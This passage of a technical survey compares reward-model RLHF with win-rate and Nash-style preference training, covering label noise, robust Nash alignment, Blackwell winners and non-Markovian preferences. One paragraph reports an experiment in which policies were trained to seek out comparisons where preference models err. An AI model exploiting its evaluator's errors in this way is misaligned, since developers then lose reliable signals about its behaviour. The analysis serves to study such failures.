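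A penalty produces a mixture, but generally in the wrong proportions. In the penalised game from Munos and colleagues, with a uniform reference policy, a penalty of τ = 0.24 turns a 70% preference into a 70/30 split. Turning a 90% preference into a 90/10 split takes τ = 0.18, so a single penalty can't match both prompts. RLHF with a uniform reference policy and a KL coefficient of 1 matches both exactly, because it makes the odds between two responses equal to the Bradley–Terry odds. The match fails if the reference policy isn't uniform. When it is uniform, the reward model has the advantage here, provided that the Bradley–Terry assumption is correct.

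Liu and colleagues mention follow-up work by Shi and colleagues (2025) on a weaker property called Smith consistency. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group, and a Smith-consistent method uses only these responses. When there are no ties, the minimax winner is Smith-consistent. If it used a response from outside the set, it would lose to the minimax winner computed from the set alone. But Smith consistency doesn't require the frequencies of the responses to match people's preferences.

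### Several criteria and the Blackwell winner

Some cycles arise because a judge combines several criteria into one preference. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues keep the criteria separate and look for a Blackwell winner, the policy whose lowest win rate across all opponents and criteria is as high as possible.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, a and b, where a always wins on accuracy and b always wins on tone. If the judge gives the two criteria equal weight, the responses tie, and every policy is a minimax winner. The Blackwell winner picks each response half the time. An opponent that always gives a then beats it in 75% of comparisons on accuracy, and one that always gives b beats it in 75% on tone, so its worst win rate is 25%. Any other mixture does worse against one of these opponents.

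The order of play matters here, so the minimax theorem fails. If the opponent had to choose its policy first, the learner could copy it and win 50% on both criteria. When the learner goes first, the opponent can see its policy and then choose which criterion to attack it on. Order would make no difference if there were only one criterion and both players could randomise. Ordinary self-play is therefore not guaranteed to find the Blackwell winner when there are several criteria. In this example it gives no guidance, since every policy ties with itself on both criteria.

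To avoid training an adversary, Zhang and colleagues make the opponent pay a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀. For a given criterion, the opponent's best policy then gives y' a probability proportional to

π₀(y') × exp(−P(π beats y')/β),

where P is the win rate on that criterion and β is the size of the penalty. This gives more weight to responses that the current policy π finds hard to beat. The algorithm can estimate it by reweighting samples from the reference policy, without training a second model. For each prompt, the algorithm, called PROSPER, finds the criterion with the worst result and updates the policy to improve on it.

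With the penalty, training targets a different solution, which Zhang and colleagues call the maximum entropy Blackwell winner. It does well against policies near the reference policy, but a policy further away may still beat it. If the penalty is very large, the opponent becomes the reference policy, and each response has a fixed score on each criterion. The developer must choose the criteria carefully, because a criterion that the judge assesses badly, or that no response can satisfy, may dominate training.

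### Letting the opponent see the answer

In a Stackelberg game, one player moves before the other. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses such a game to search for errors in preference models. It describes Stackelberg learning from human feedback (Pásztor and colleagues, 2026) as having the same sequence of moves, with preferences as the objective. A leader responds to the prompt, and a follower sees that response before giving its own. The leader chooses its policy knowing that the follower will try to beat the leader's response.

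The leader has no reason to randomise here, because the follower sees the actual response and not just the probabilities. The leader instead follows the minimax voting rule and gives the response whose worst defeat is mildest, which is b in the earlier a, b, c example. If one response beats all the others, the leader chooses it, and it is also the minimax winner.

Formenti and colleagues give an exact solution for games of this kind in which both players pay a KL penalty. With preferences as the payoff, the leader gives y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(−L(y)/τ), where τ is the leader's penalty and

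L(y) = τ' × log(average of exp(P(y' beats y)/τ')).

The average is over responses y' from the follower's reference policy, and τ' is the follower's penalty. When τ' is very large, L(y) is the average rate at which y loses to that policy, so the leader's policy is the same as IPO's against a fixed opponent. When τ' is very small, L(y) approaches y's worst loss rate. The leader's policy therefore comes from a fixed score for each response, even when the preferences are cyclic.

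The follower can also take an existing answer and offer one that raters prefer. But repeating this in a cycle never settles on an answer. In the example, the follower would replace b with a, a with c, and c with b again.

The leader may also choose a response that loses to every other response. Suppose raters prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each by 67% to 33%, and prefer each of the three to a fourth response, d, by 51% to 49%. The leader always gives d, because d never loses by more than 51% to 49%, while a, b and c each lose to one response by 67% to 33%. The minimax winner gives a, b and c a third of the time each and never gives d.

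## Noisy comparisons and errors in the learned preferences

In theory, win-rate training has no general advantage over a reward model when the labels contain random mistakes, because these mistakes change neither the minimax winner nor the reward model's ranking of the responses. Dropping the scalar score is also a disadvantage, because a preference model has more to learn from the same number of comparisons.

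### Four kinds of error

The simplest kind of noise is a random flip, where a rater prefers y but records y'. Disagreement between raters is different, because every label may be correct. With one label per person, a developer can't tell the two apart. If y wins 70% of comparisons, it could be that 70% of people prefer it and every label is correct, that everyone prefers it and 30% of the labels are wrong, or that 90% prefer it and 25% of the labels are wrong. If everyone prefers y, the policy should always give it, but if only 70% do, always giving y leaves the other 30% with the answer they like less. Reward models and preference models are both trained only on the 70% win rate, so neither can distinguish these cases.

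A biased judge errs in the same direction every time, so more labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong result. If a judge favors long answers, a reward model learns to score them highly, and they win more often in self-play. Some biases are easy to remove. For example, PairRM, a small model that reads two responses together, gives different results depending on which response comes first. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh et al., 2026) cancels this bias by combining the results from both orders.

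Errors of judgement are harder to remove. In one example, a woman writes that she is frustrated with her boyfriend, who has just suggested breaking up. One summary wrongly says she wants to break up. Two of the three language models judging the summaries marked it down for this, but the third preferred it and called the claim a reasonable inference.

The last kind is estimation error, the gap between the true preference function and the one a developer learns from finite data. It shrinks as the developer collects more labels, but only for the response pairs those labels cover.

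### Random flips

Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, whichever pair it concerns. Response y then wins a recorded comparison if the rater prefers y and records it correctly, or prefers y' and records the opposite:

recorded P(y beats y') = (1 − e) × P(y beats y') + e × (1 − P(y beats y')).

In terms of margins, this is

recorded m(y, y') = (1 − 2e) × m(y, y').

If 10% of labels are flipped, every margin falls to 80% of its true value. As long as the flip rate is below one half, no margin changes sign, and each policy's average margin against each opponent shrinks by the same factor. The minimax winner therefore stays the same, even when the preferences are cyclic.

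The same is true of the ranking that a reward model learns. A response with an average win rate of B has a recorded average of e + (1 − 2e)B, so the responses keep their order. As shown earlier, Bradley–Terry scores follow that order. With unlimited data and no KL penalty, reward training and self-play each have the same target as they would with perfect labels.

Both methods need more data when some labels are flipped. Flips shrink the margins but leave the sampling error about the same, so at a flip rate of e, finding the winner of a close pair takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

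| Share of labels flipped | Share of each margin that remains | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |

With a KL penalty, flips also change the trained policy. In the penalised game from Munos and colleagues, flipping a fraction e of the labels has the same effect as raising the penalty from τ to τ/(1 − 2e). If 25% of labels are wrong, this has the effect of doubling the penalty, and a developer who knows the flip rate can undo it by halving τ. The same adjustment works for IPO.

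Bradley–Terry scores are harder to correct because flips shrink large score gaps by a larger factor than small ones. With 20% flips, a 90% preference looks like 74%, and the score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A 99% preference looks like 79%, and the gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35, so no single change to the KL coefficient β restores both gaps.

A developer can correct the loss instead. Let ℓ(y, y') = −log σ(r(y) − r(y')) be the usual loss when y is the recorded winner, where σ is the logistic function. The corrected loss is

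[(1 − e) × ℓ(y, y') − e × ℓ(y', y)] / (1 − 2e).

If the rater prefers y, the label is correct with probability 1 − e. With probability e it is wrong, and y and y' swap places in the formula. Averaged over these two cases, the ℓ(y', y) terms cancel, and ℓ(y, y') has a coefficient of ((1 − e)² − e²)/(1 − 2e), which is 1. The average loss is therefore the same as with clean labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies this correction to DPO.

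The correction can make overfitting worse. If every recorded label on a pair favours y, the corrected loss falls without limit as the score gap grows, while the ordinary loss levels off at zero. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by building the mistakes into the predicted probability. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5% and keeps every predicted win rate between 5% and 95%. Ahmed and colleagues mention several other methods that make reward-based training or DPO more robust to noisy data, and point out that they all rely on the Bradley–Terry model. But a developer can use the same corrections when fitting a preference model, so they don't settle the choice between the two approaches.

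The minimax winner does have an advantage when raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Suppose that a beats b 60% of the time and c 90% of the time, and that b beats c 85% of the time. These preferences nearly fit a Bradley–Terry model, and a has the highest average win rate, 75%. Now suppose that raters find a and c hard to compare and mislabel 40% of those comparisons, but make no mistakes on the other pairs. The recorded win rate of a against c falls to 58%, which lowers a's average to 59%. Since b's average is still 62.5%, a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair now ranks b first. The minimax winner is still a, because a still beats both of the others. In general, a response that beats every other remains the minimax winner as long as the error rate on each pair is below 50%, even if the rates differ between pairs.

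This protection doesn't extend to cycles. In the earlier a, b, c example with margins of 0.4, 1 and 1, suppose raters mislabel a quarter of the comparisons between b and c. The minimax winner of the recorded preferences then picks a, b and c with probabilities of about 26%, 53% and 21%. Under the true preferences, it wins only 45% of its comparisons with b.

### Two options and an even split

In the earlier example from Swamy and colleagues, two options, a and b, each please half the population. If the developer mistakenly estimates that 51% prefer a, the minimax winner always chooses a and ignores the half who prefer b, just as a reward-trained policy does. Errors this large are common, since more than half of all samples of 1,000 labels would be off by at least one percentage point.

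The estimated margin of a over b is 0.02. A policy that picks a with probability w therefore has a margin of 0.02w against b and −0.02(1 − w) against a. Its worst margin is highest when w = 1.

With two options, self-play is a form of reward maximisation. The opponent is the current policy π, but m(a, π) − m(b, π) = m(a, b) = 0.02 for every π, so the algorithm behaves as if a had a fixed score 0.02 higher than b's. With exact margins, a step size of 1 and equal starting probabilities, it picks a 99% of the time after 230 rounds. The same update with the Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.04 takes 115 rounds.

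A perfect estimate wouldn't help either, because at exactly 50% every margin is zero and every policy is a minimax winner, including the one that always picks a. A developer may prefer an even mixture because it gives everyone the same chance of getting the answer they like, but the minimax criterion scores the mixture the same as a single option. That preference is a reason to add a fairness requirement or a penalty.

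With an even reference policy and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the penalised game gives response *a* 52.5% of the time and reward training gives it 60% of the time. The results differ because the two methods measure preferences on different scales. With a coefficient of 0.4, reward training also gives *a* 52.5% of the time. The greater stability that Munos and colleagues describe appears only when there are three or more responses and the preferences among them form a cycle.

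### The experiment with flipped labels

Swamy and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robot tasks from the DMControl suite, first with perfect labels and then with some labels flipped at random. With perfect labels, the preferred trajectory was always the one with the higher total reward under the task's own reward function. This should suit a reward model well, because adding up a score for each step explains every comparison.

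Both methods used the reinforcement learning algorithm soft actor-critic with the same network sizes, but they assigned rewards to trajectories differently. Self-play based the reward on a queue of the last 100 trajectories. The other method fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to comparisons between whole trajectories, and updated it every 256 policy updates with a batch of 64 comparisons.

This reward model was stronger than the one in the standard pipeline because it kept learning from new comparisons during training. When the researchers froze it partway through, performance consistently declined. But they left out some common improvements, such as combining several reward models or choosing the most informative comparisons, to compare the basic approaches.

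With perfect labels, self-play matched or beat the reward model. The researchers measured performance against the number of simulation steps and did not try to minimise the number of comparisons either method used. Their results therefore show faster learning per step, which matters when judgements are easy to collect, but not which method would learn more from a limited number of human labels.

The researchers then flipped each label with a fixed probability. In this test, mentioned earlier, self-play only matched the reward model in some environments and did worse in others. They conclude that learning a reward model has limited value when raters are always right but can help a lot when labels are noisy.

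The amount of averaging in self-play depends on the size of the queue. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and a trajectory is better than all of its opponents. Its expected margin is 0.6, and random flips add an error with a standard deviation of 0.08 for a queue of 100, or 0.25 for a queue of 10. Because of the noise, the researchers used a queue of 100 in these experiments, compared with 10 in their experiments on non-Markovian preferences. The drawback of a long queue is that its older opponents no longer resemble the current policy. To keep the preference information from becoming too stale, the researchers also cut the store of past experience from a million steps to 100,000.

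A reward model averages over far more data than self-play does. A robot passes through similar states in many trajectories, so each comparison helps the reward model score similar steps in other trajectories, while self-play uses the comparison only to reward the trajectory it was made for. For both methods, soft actor-critic's critic, a network that predicts future reward, also smooths out some of the noise.

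The two experiments count against the claim that self-play is more robust to noise. Self-play did as well as the reward model or better when the labels were perfect, but only as well or worse with flipped labels, so noise lowered its performance relative to the reward model's. Yet the paper's abstract describes self-play as "maintaining robustness to the intransitive and stochastic preferences" that occur in practice. That is defensible if it means that self-play still learns from noisy labels, but not if it means that noise harms self-play less than it harms a reward model.

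The researchers present the flips as a model of disagreement between annotators, but the experiment measures success by the hidden true reward, so every flipped label is an error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about raters who want different things. The researchers suggest testing whether a learned preference model, which would average over labels as a reward model does, helps self-play close the gap.

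Few theoretical results cover noise in these methods, either. Zhou and colleagues compare several game-based methods, but list a guarantee under random errors in the win-rate estimates only for their own method, EGPO. Its last policy approaches the equilibrium as fast as it does without noise, but may stop at a distance of order σ²/(ητ²), where σ² measures the noise, η is the step size and τ is the KL penalty. In this bound, halving τ to get closer to the minimax winner quadruples the error due to noise.

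### Why a scalar score needs fewer labels

For language models, both approaches usually train against learned preferences, so their results depend on how accurate those preferences are. Suppose every estimated win rate is within δ of the true one. The minimax winner of the estimated preferences has an estimated win rate of at least 50% against any opponent, so its true win rate is at least 50% − δ. The same argument applies to the response that a Bradley–Terry model scores highest, because the model predicts that it wins at least half the time against every other response. The method with the smaller maximum error in its estimated win rates therefore has the stronger guarantee.

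Formenti and colleagues compare these errors in a simple setting where a scalar reward is correct. One prompt has K responses, and each pair of responses has n independent labels. The true win rate of response i against response j is ½ + r(i) − r(j), where the scores r lie between −¼ and ¼ and sum to zero. This is a linear version of the Bradley–Terry model.

Without the scalar assumption, the natural estimate for each pair is the share of its n labels that i won. With probability at least 1 − q, every estimate is then within

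√( log(K(K − 1)/q) / (2n) )

of the true win rate. With the scalar assumption, the developer can estimate r(i) by adding up how far i's win rate against each other response is above or below one half, and dividing by K. With the same probability, every predicted win rate is then within

√( 2(K − 1) × log(2K/q) / (nK²) ).

The second bound falls as K grows because each response's score uses all n(K − 1) labels that involve it. The table gives both bounds for 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence.

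| Responses | Total labels | Error bound, each pair separately | Error bound, scalar scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,500 | 19 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 495,000 | 25 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | about 50 million | 29 points | 1.5 points |

The ratio between the bounds grows roughly like √K. Formenti and colleagues note that these are only upper bounds, but the difference isn't an artefact of the proof. For pairs that are close to even, the standard deviation is 1/(2√n) for the separate estimate and 1/√(2nK) for the scalar estimate. With K = 100 responses and n = 100 labels per pair, these are 5 and 0.7 percentage points.

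When no score fits the preferences, collecting more labels reduces the scalar estimate's sampling error but does not remove the error from assuming that such a score exists.

The choice therefore depends on how far the preferences depart from a scalar score. Ahmed and colleagues measured this for PairRM's preferences between summaries from three trained models. The closest Bradley–Terry model for each group of three summaries gave win rates that differed from PairRM's by 3.1 percentage points on average, and only 1.4% of the groups formed a cycle. If the scalar prediction for a pair is off by 3.1 points and has almost no sampling error, estimating that pair's win rate separately becomes more accurate than the scalar prediction only after about 260 labels on the pair if it is close to even, or about 50 if one side wins 95% of the time. These thresholds are rough, because a Bradley–Terry model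 fitted to more responses may be further off. Human preferences may also depart from a scalar score by more than PairRM's do.

No developer collects dozens of labels on every pair of responses to a prompt. A neural preference model also shares information across pairs by learning general features of good responses. Its error should lie between the two extremes in Formenti and colleagues' example.

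### Which pairs the data must cover

A preference model also needs data on more kinds of comparison than a reward model does. Suppose a developer's data show that responses a and b tie, but include no comparisons with a third response, c. The developer also knows that a or b is a minimax winner. If a scalar reward explains the preferences, a and b have the same score, so the developer can choose either.

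Without a scalar reward, two different situations fit these data. In one, a beats c 60% of the time and c always beats b, so always picking a is safe. In the other, b beats c 60% of the time and c always beats a, so the policy should always pick b. A policy that always picks the wrong response loses every comparison with c. No policy, even one that mixes all three responses, can guarantee a win rate above 43% in both situations. The data include the minimax winner in each case, but the developer also needs to know how that response does against c.

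Cui and Du prove a general version of this in *When Are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?* (2022). Finding an equilibrium from a fixed dataset requires data that cover both the equilibrium strategies and what happens when either player switches to another strategy while the other stays at the equilibrium. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that the same difficulty applies to learning from general preferences. With a scalar reward, a sufficiently cautious method can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, but no method can guarantee this for general preferences from such data alone.

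Self-play makes coverage harder because both responses come from the policy being trained. If 70% of its responses resemble those in the training data, only 49% of the pairs contain two such responses. This share falls as training moves the policy further from the reference policy.

Formenti and colleagues point out that training also tends to move a policy towards responses that the preference model overvalues, so the model's errors grow in importance instead of averaging out. They trained several preference models and compared the average prediction with labels from a synthetic judge that stood in for people. On 37,614 comparisons held back from training, the average favoured the wrong response 24% of the time, rising to 41% in the tenth of comparisons on which the models disagreed most.

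They then trained two policies, one of which was rewarded for finding comparisons on which the models disagreed. At the start, about 10% of the policies' comparisons exceeded a fixed threshold of disagreement. After 500 training steps, about half did. Ordinary self-play doesn't reward disagreement, so this experiment doesn't measure how often self-play exploits errors. It does show that optimisation can quickly find comparisons on which a preference model is unreliable, a danger that also exists for reward models.

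### Training against the worst plausible preferences

Standard Nash methods treat the learned preferences as exact, so a policy may depend on margins small enough to be due to noise. Ahmed and colleagues call this a fragile consensus. Their method, Robust Nash Alignment, lets the opponent choose both its own policy and the preference function, the latter from a set of plausible functions around the estimate.

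A preference function p belongs to this set if

sum over all pairs of KL(p, p̂) ≤ ρ,

where p̂ is the estimated preference function and KL measures how far apart their two win rates are on a pair. The radius ρ is a single budget that the opponent can spend across all pairs. Turning a 52% majority into a tie costs about 0.001, while doing the same to a 75% majority costs 0.14 and to a 90% majority 0.51. As a rough guide, for three responses, ρ = 0.2 corresponds to a 95% confidence region after about 20 labels per pair. After 80 labels, the corresponding radius is 0.05.

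Ignoring the KL penalties, the policy is guaranteed at least its worst-case win rate over this set if the set contains the true preferences. As in the ordinary game, this guarantee can't exceed 50%, and it is usually lower because the opponent also chooses the preferences.

Solving this problem exactly is hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation with four players: the policy, its opponent, the preference function and a multiplier that penalizes the opponent for using up its budget. They prove that the average policy approaches the best possible worst-case result at a rate of about 1/√T after T rounds, except for a remaining error of up to ργ, where γ is the smallest multiplier they allow. Their proof requires γ to be at least 1/(4τ). With ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, as in their first experiment, ργ is at least 1, which is the whole range of a win rate. This error disappears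 under a further condition on the multiplier. They say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

The first experiment used 60 artificial prompts, each with three responses whose preferences formed a cycle. One majority in each cycle was slim, between 51.5% and 54%, and the other two were between 75% and 90%. The baseline was a version of Nash-MD, the method from Munos and colleagues, trained on the estimated preferences. Ahmed and colleagues measured the worst-case payoff, a win rate adjusted for the KL penalties. At the radius used in training, the robust policies had a higher worst-case payoff than the baseline on all 60 prompts. The average gains were 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 for radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

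With a budget of 0.2, the opponent can overturn a 75% majority, although they describe the larger majorities as out of its reach. Part of the gain at the larger radii may therefore come from protection against changes much bigger than the reversal of a slim margin.

Too much caution made the results worse. At a test radius of 0.05, the policies trained with radii of 0.2 and 0.4 did worse on average than the baseline, and the policy trained with 0.4 didn't beat it on any prompt. A developer who overestimates the uncertainty can therefore end up with a worse policy than one who ignores it.

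The second experiment used 8,000 prompts from film reviews, each with eight continuations. Three simulated groups of raters preferred detailed, concise or balanced text, and the estimated preferences were the average of the three. Ahmed and colleagues drew 600 random preference functions around this average and calculated the share under which the robust policy won at least half its comparisons with the baseline. This share ranged from 77% to 99% in their main table.

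These figures don't measure the size of the advantage, since a policy that won 50.1% of comparisons under every preference function would score 100%. The share also fell as the changes to the preferences grew, as one would expect if the robust policy were already slightly better than the baseline under the original preferences, perhaps for reasons unrelated to robustness.

The third experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. PairRM provided the preferences for training, and three larger language models judged the resulting summaries of 1,000 posts.

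| Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% | 58% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 63% | 62% | 73% |

The figures are the robust policy's win rates against Nash-MD, with a margin of error of about three points. The robust policy clearly won in five of the six cases and tied in the other. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Bradley–Terry model as the source of preferences and with a second language model, Gemma-2B. Of those 12 results, eight were clear wins, three were ties and one was a clear loss.

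The judges in this experiment have different preferences from PairRM's, so the experiment tests whether a policy still does well when the judge changes, but not how random label errors affect it. The robust method also trains a separate opponent, whereas Nash-MD uses a mixture of the current and reference policies as the opponent. A version with the trained opponent but fixed preferences would show how much of the gain comes from allowing for uncertainty, but the only baseline is Nash-MD. No experiment includes a policy trained with a reward model, so the results show that a Nash method can be made more robust, but not that it is then more robust than reward-based training.

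## Preferences that depend on the whole course of behaviour

The third robustness claim is that win-rate training can learn preferences that depend on a whole course of behaviour. Swamy and colleagues support it with an experiment in which self-play did better than a reward model that scores one step at a time. But the experiment tests the restriction to single steps, not the use of scalar scores, because a reward model that scored the whole trajectory could represent the same preference with a single number.

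### What a sum of step scores leaves out

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Reward models for robots usually score a trajectory by adding up such rewards:

G = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, a_H),

where H is the number of steps. The difference between two totals then gives the probability of a win, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A preference is non-Markovian if no sum of this kind can explain it.

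Suppose a robot moves for two steps, each fast or slow, and its recorded state is the same at both steps. A rater prefers any attempt that ends slow to any that ends fast. Between two that end slow, she prefers the one that started fast, and she is indifferent between two that end fast. The table gives each attempt's average margin against a policy that picks each speed half the time. In the last column, f and s are the step scores for fast and slow.

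| Attempt | Average margin | Sum of step scores |
|---|---|---|
| fast, slow | +0.75 | f + s |
| slow, slow | +0.25 | 2s |
| slow, fast | −0.50 | f + s |
| fast, fast | −0.50 | 2f |

The rater always prefers "fast, slow" to "slow, fast", but both have total reward f + s, so the reward model predicts an even split. If all pairs are equally common, the best fit scores slow above fast. A policy trained on this reward moves slowly throughout and loses every comparison with "fast, slow".

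Giving each whole attempt a single score avoids this problem. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, from top to bottom, rank the attempts correctly, and multiplying them by a large enough number brings the Bradley–Terry predictions as close to the rater's choices as required. Adding a clock to the state would also work, because the reward could then favour speed at the first step and slowness at the second.

Whether a preference is Markovian therefore depends on what the state includes. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by adding a hidden state h that acts as a memory. Each step updates h using its previous value and the current state and action, and the reward becomes R(s, a, h). Since h could store the full history so far, any score for a whole trajectory can take this form.

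The memory can represent a fact about the world that the recorded state omits, such as whether the robot has already picked up a key. It can also represent something in the rater's mind, such as the peak–end rule, which Early and colleagues describe as the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. A developer would want to learn the first kind of dependence, but may not want a policy that exploits the second by optimising only the ending.

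### From one win rate to a reward for every step

Self-play doesn't need a score for each step because it only requires a judgement of which of two trajectories is better. The rater or program making that judgement can use any feature of the trajectories, including the order of events. The win rate is one number for the whole trajectory, but most reinforcement learning algorithms use a reward at every step, so Swamy and colleagues give each of the H steps an equal share, r/H.

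According to their Lemma 2.7, this leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The H shares add up to r, so every policy keeps the same expected total. The proof doesn't depend on win rates, so a developer could split a scalar score for a whole trajectory in the same way.

Swamy and colleagues report that the split makes learning faster in practice. One likely reason is discounting. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, used a discount factor of 0.99, so at the first step, a reward that arrives only at the end of a 1,000-step attempt would count for about 0.004% of its value. With equal shares, some of the reward arrives immediately.

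But dividing the margin equally doesn't show which steps produced it. If a trajectory has a margin of +0.6 over 1,000 steps, a stumble and a good stride each get 0.0006. The algorithm has to learn from many trajectories that stumbles are more common in losing ones.

The algorithm's critic predicts future reward from the current state and action alone. But the reward at each step depends on the whole trajectory, including what happened before that step, so the same state and action can lead to different rewards. Swamy and colleagues warn that this can make a good critic difficult to learn.

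In the two-step example, each step earns half of the attempt's margin. If the policy picks each speed half the time, a critic that can't tell the two steps apart estimates a future reward of −0.0625 for fast and +0.0625 for slow. This pushes the policy towards moving slowly at both steps. A critic with a memory estimates +0.125 for starting fast and −0.125 for starting slow. After a fast start, it estimates +0.375 for slow and −0.25 for fast, so it leads the policy to move fast and then slow, which is the attempt the rater likes best.

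Comparing whole trajectories lets the judge take earlier steps into account, but the policy needs a memory to do the same. Without one, a policy that moves fast with probability q produces "fast, slow" with probability q(1 − q) and ends fast with probability q. Its margin against a policy that always moves slowly is q(1 − q) − q = −q², which is never positive. Always moving slowly is therefore the minimax winner among policies without a memory, and self-play produces the same behaviour as the Markovian reward model.

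### The last-quarter experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested a more complicated preference of this kind on simulated robots. The robot had to earn as much reward as possible over the whole attempt while keeping its total for the last quarter below a limit, r_max. A policy that earns reward at a constant rate can collect at most 4 × r_max without breaking the limit. To collect more, a policy has to earn reward faster in the first three quarters and then slow down in the last.

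Each method was run with ten random seeds. The reward model was Markovian, so it could only compare whole trajectories by adding up scores for single states and actions. Self-play consistently passed 4 × r_max, while the reward-model method often had difficulty reaching it.

Besides the use of scalar scores, the two methods differed in the information available to them. The program that judged self-play's trajectories had the total for the last quarter, but the reward model had no input from which to calculate it. A simple score can capture the task if each trajectory that respects the limit gets its total reward and every other trajectory gets a large negative number. The preference is neither cyclic nor noisy, so it doesn't require a game. Adding a clock and a running total for the last quarter would even make it Markovian. The experiment didn't include a reward model with these inputs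 or one that takes in the whole trajectory, so it can't show that the scalar score caused the failure.

The result is still informative about learning. For any deterministic Markovian policy, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal, for example a reward that is 1 whenever the robot takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. So if self-play found a good deterministic policy, a step-by-step reward existed that would have made it optimal. The Bradley–Terry reward was instead fitted to explain all the recorded comparisons, including those between poor trajectories.

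The policies in this experiment were Markovian as well, and Swamy and colleagues say this is why the task is hard. A robot without a clock can hold back late in the attempt only if its state, such as its posture, has changed by then. Their convergence guarantee for multi-step tasks instead covers policies that can use the full history, and the algorithm in the theorem runs a separate no-regret learner for every possible history. With only ten states and two actions, there are about five trillion histories by the tenth step. The guarantee limits the number of rounds, but the algorithm has to update all of these learners in each round.

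The gap between theorem and experiment also affects which mixtures are possible. Suppose the minimax winner in a two-step task with a single state is to move fast in both steps on half of the attempts and slowly in both steps on the other half. No Markovian policy can do this, even if it knows which step it is on, because it chooses its second speed without knowing its first. The developer would have to pick one of two policies at random before each attempt, or train a policy with memory.

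### Reward models with a memory

Early and colleagues show that a scalar reward can capture this kind of dependence. They built reward models around a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that updates an internal memory at each step, and tested them on five simulated tasks. In one, treasure is worth nothing until the agent has collected a key from another place. In another, time spent in a charging zone raises the treasure's value. In both tasks, the recorded state contains only the agent's position.

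The models learned from a numerical score that a program gave each trajectory, so the experiments didn't involve comparisons or human raters. On the key task, the mean squared error in predicting the scores of new trajectories was 7.8 for a Markovian model and 0.4 for the researchers' preferred LSTM model. That model was also fairly resistant to wrong labels. With one exception, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the labels before it did as badly as the Markovian model did with correct ones.

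They then trained policies on the learned rewards and gave each policy the reward model's memory as an extra input. Agents that received the true reward but no memory performed poorly, which agrees with the two-step example. In the hardest task, a lunar lander had to stay on its pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover. Policies trained with the preferred model learned to hover reliably and outperformed policies that had the true reward and the true hidden state.

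An LSTM can also divide credit more precisely than an equal split. One of the models predicts the trajectory's total after every step and uses the change in this prediction as the reward for that step. Picking up the key could therefore earn a reward when it happens, and the changes add up to the final prediction. This model's step rewards were often poor, because it had learned only to predict totals. Models that produced a reward at each step and learned from the sum of these rewards did better.

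In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) learned a reward model from comparisons by real people. The reward at each step depends on everything up to that step, and a clip's score is a weighted sum of these rewards. The weights depend on the whole clip, so a few critical moments can decide the comparison. They compared this model with a Markovian reward model and an LSTM by using each learned reward to train policies from fixed datasets. The table gives averages over eight runs, as normalised scores for the first two groups of tasks and success rates for the third.

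| Tasks | True task reward | Markovian model | LSTM model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The Preference Transformer had the best average of the three learned rewards in every group, although its lead on the robot-arm tasks was small. Memory alone doesn't explain this, because the LSTM also has memory and did worse than the Markovian model on those tasks. The weights and the transformer architecture may account for much of the gain. The tasks also don't need a non-Markovian reward, since the ordinary task reward gave the best average in each group. If memory helped, it did so by letting the model predict people's judgements of the clips more accurately.

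Kim and colleagues also use different objectives in the two stages of training. They predict which clip people prefer from the weighted sum of step rewards, but then train the policy on the step rewards without the weights. A policy that maximises the unweighted total does not necessarily produce the clips with the highest predicted preference.

Neither study includes a win-rate method, so they don't show which approach learns such preferences better. They do show that a developer can drop the Markov assumption and keep the scalar score. Self-play with a learned preference model also needs a network that can process whole trajectories, since it has to compare two of them. A reward model with a memory still can't represent a cyclic preference over trajectories, like the one in the earlier Ant experiment.

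### Single answers, conversations and long tasks

A language model's reward model normally scores the whole prompt and response together. If we treat each word as an action and the text so far as the state, the state contains the full history, so any score for the finished text is a Markovian reward that arrives with the last word. The policy also has access to everything it has written. For single answers, win-rate training therefore has no advantage of the kind that Swamy and colleagues found with robots.

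Conversations are a better test because raters may judge one turn at a time. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Asking the user for details may be best, but a rater who hasn't read the rest of the conversation can't tell whether the question led to a better answer.

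They therefore compare complete conversations and extend the penalised game from Munos and colleagues to several turns. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), estimates a value for each possible reply y after a partial conversation x:

Q(x, y) = expected win rate of the finished conversation − τ × expected KL penalties from this turn on.

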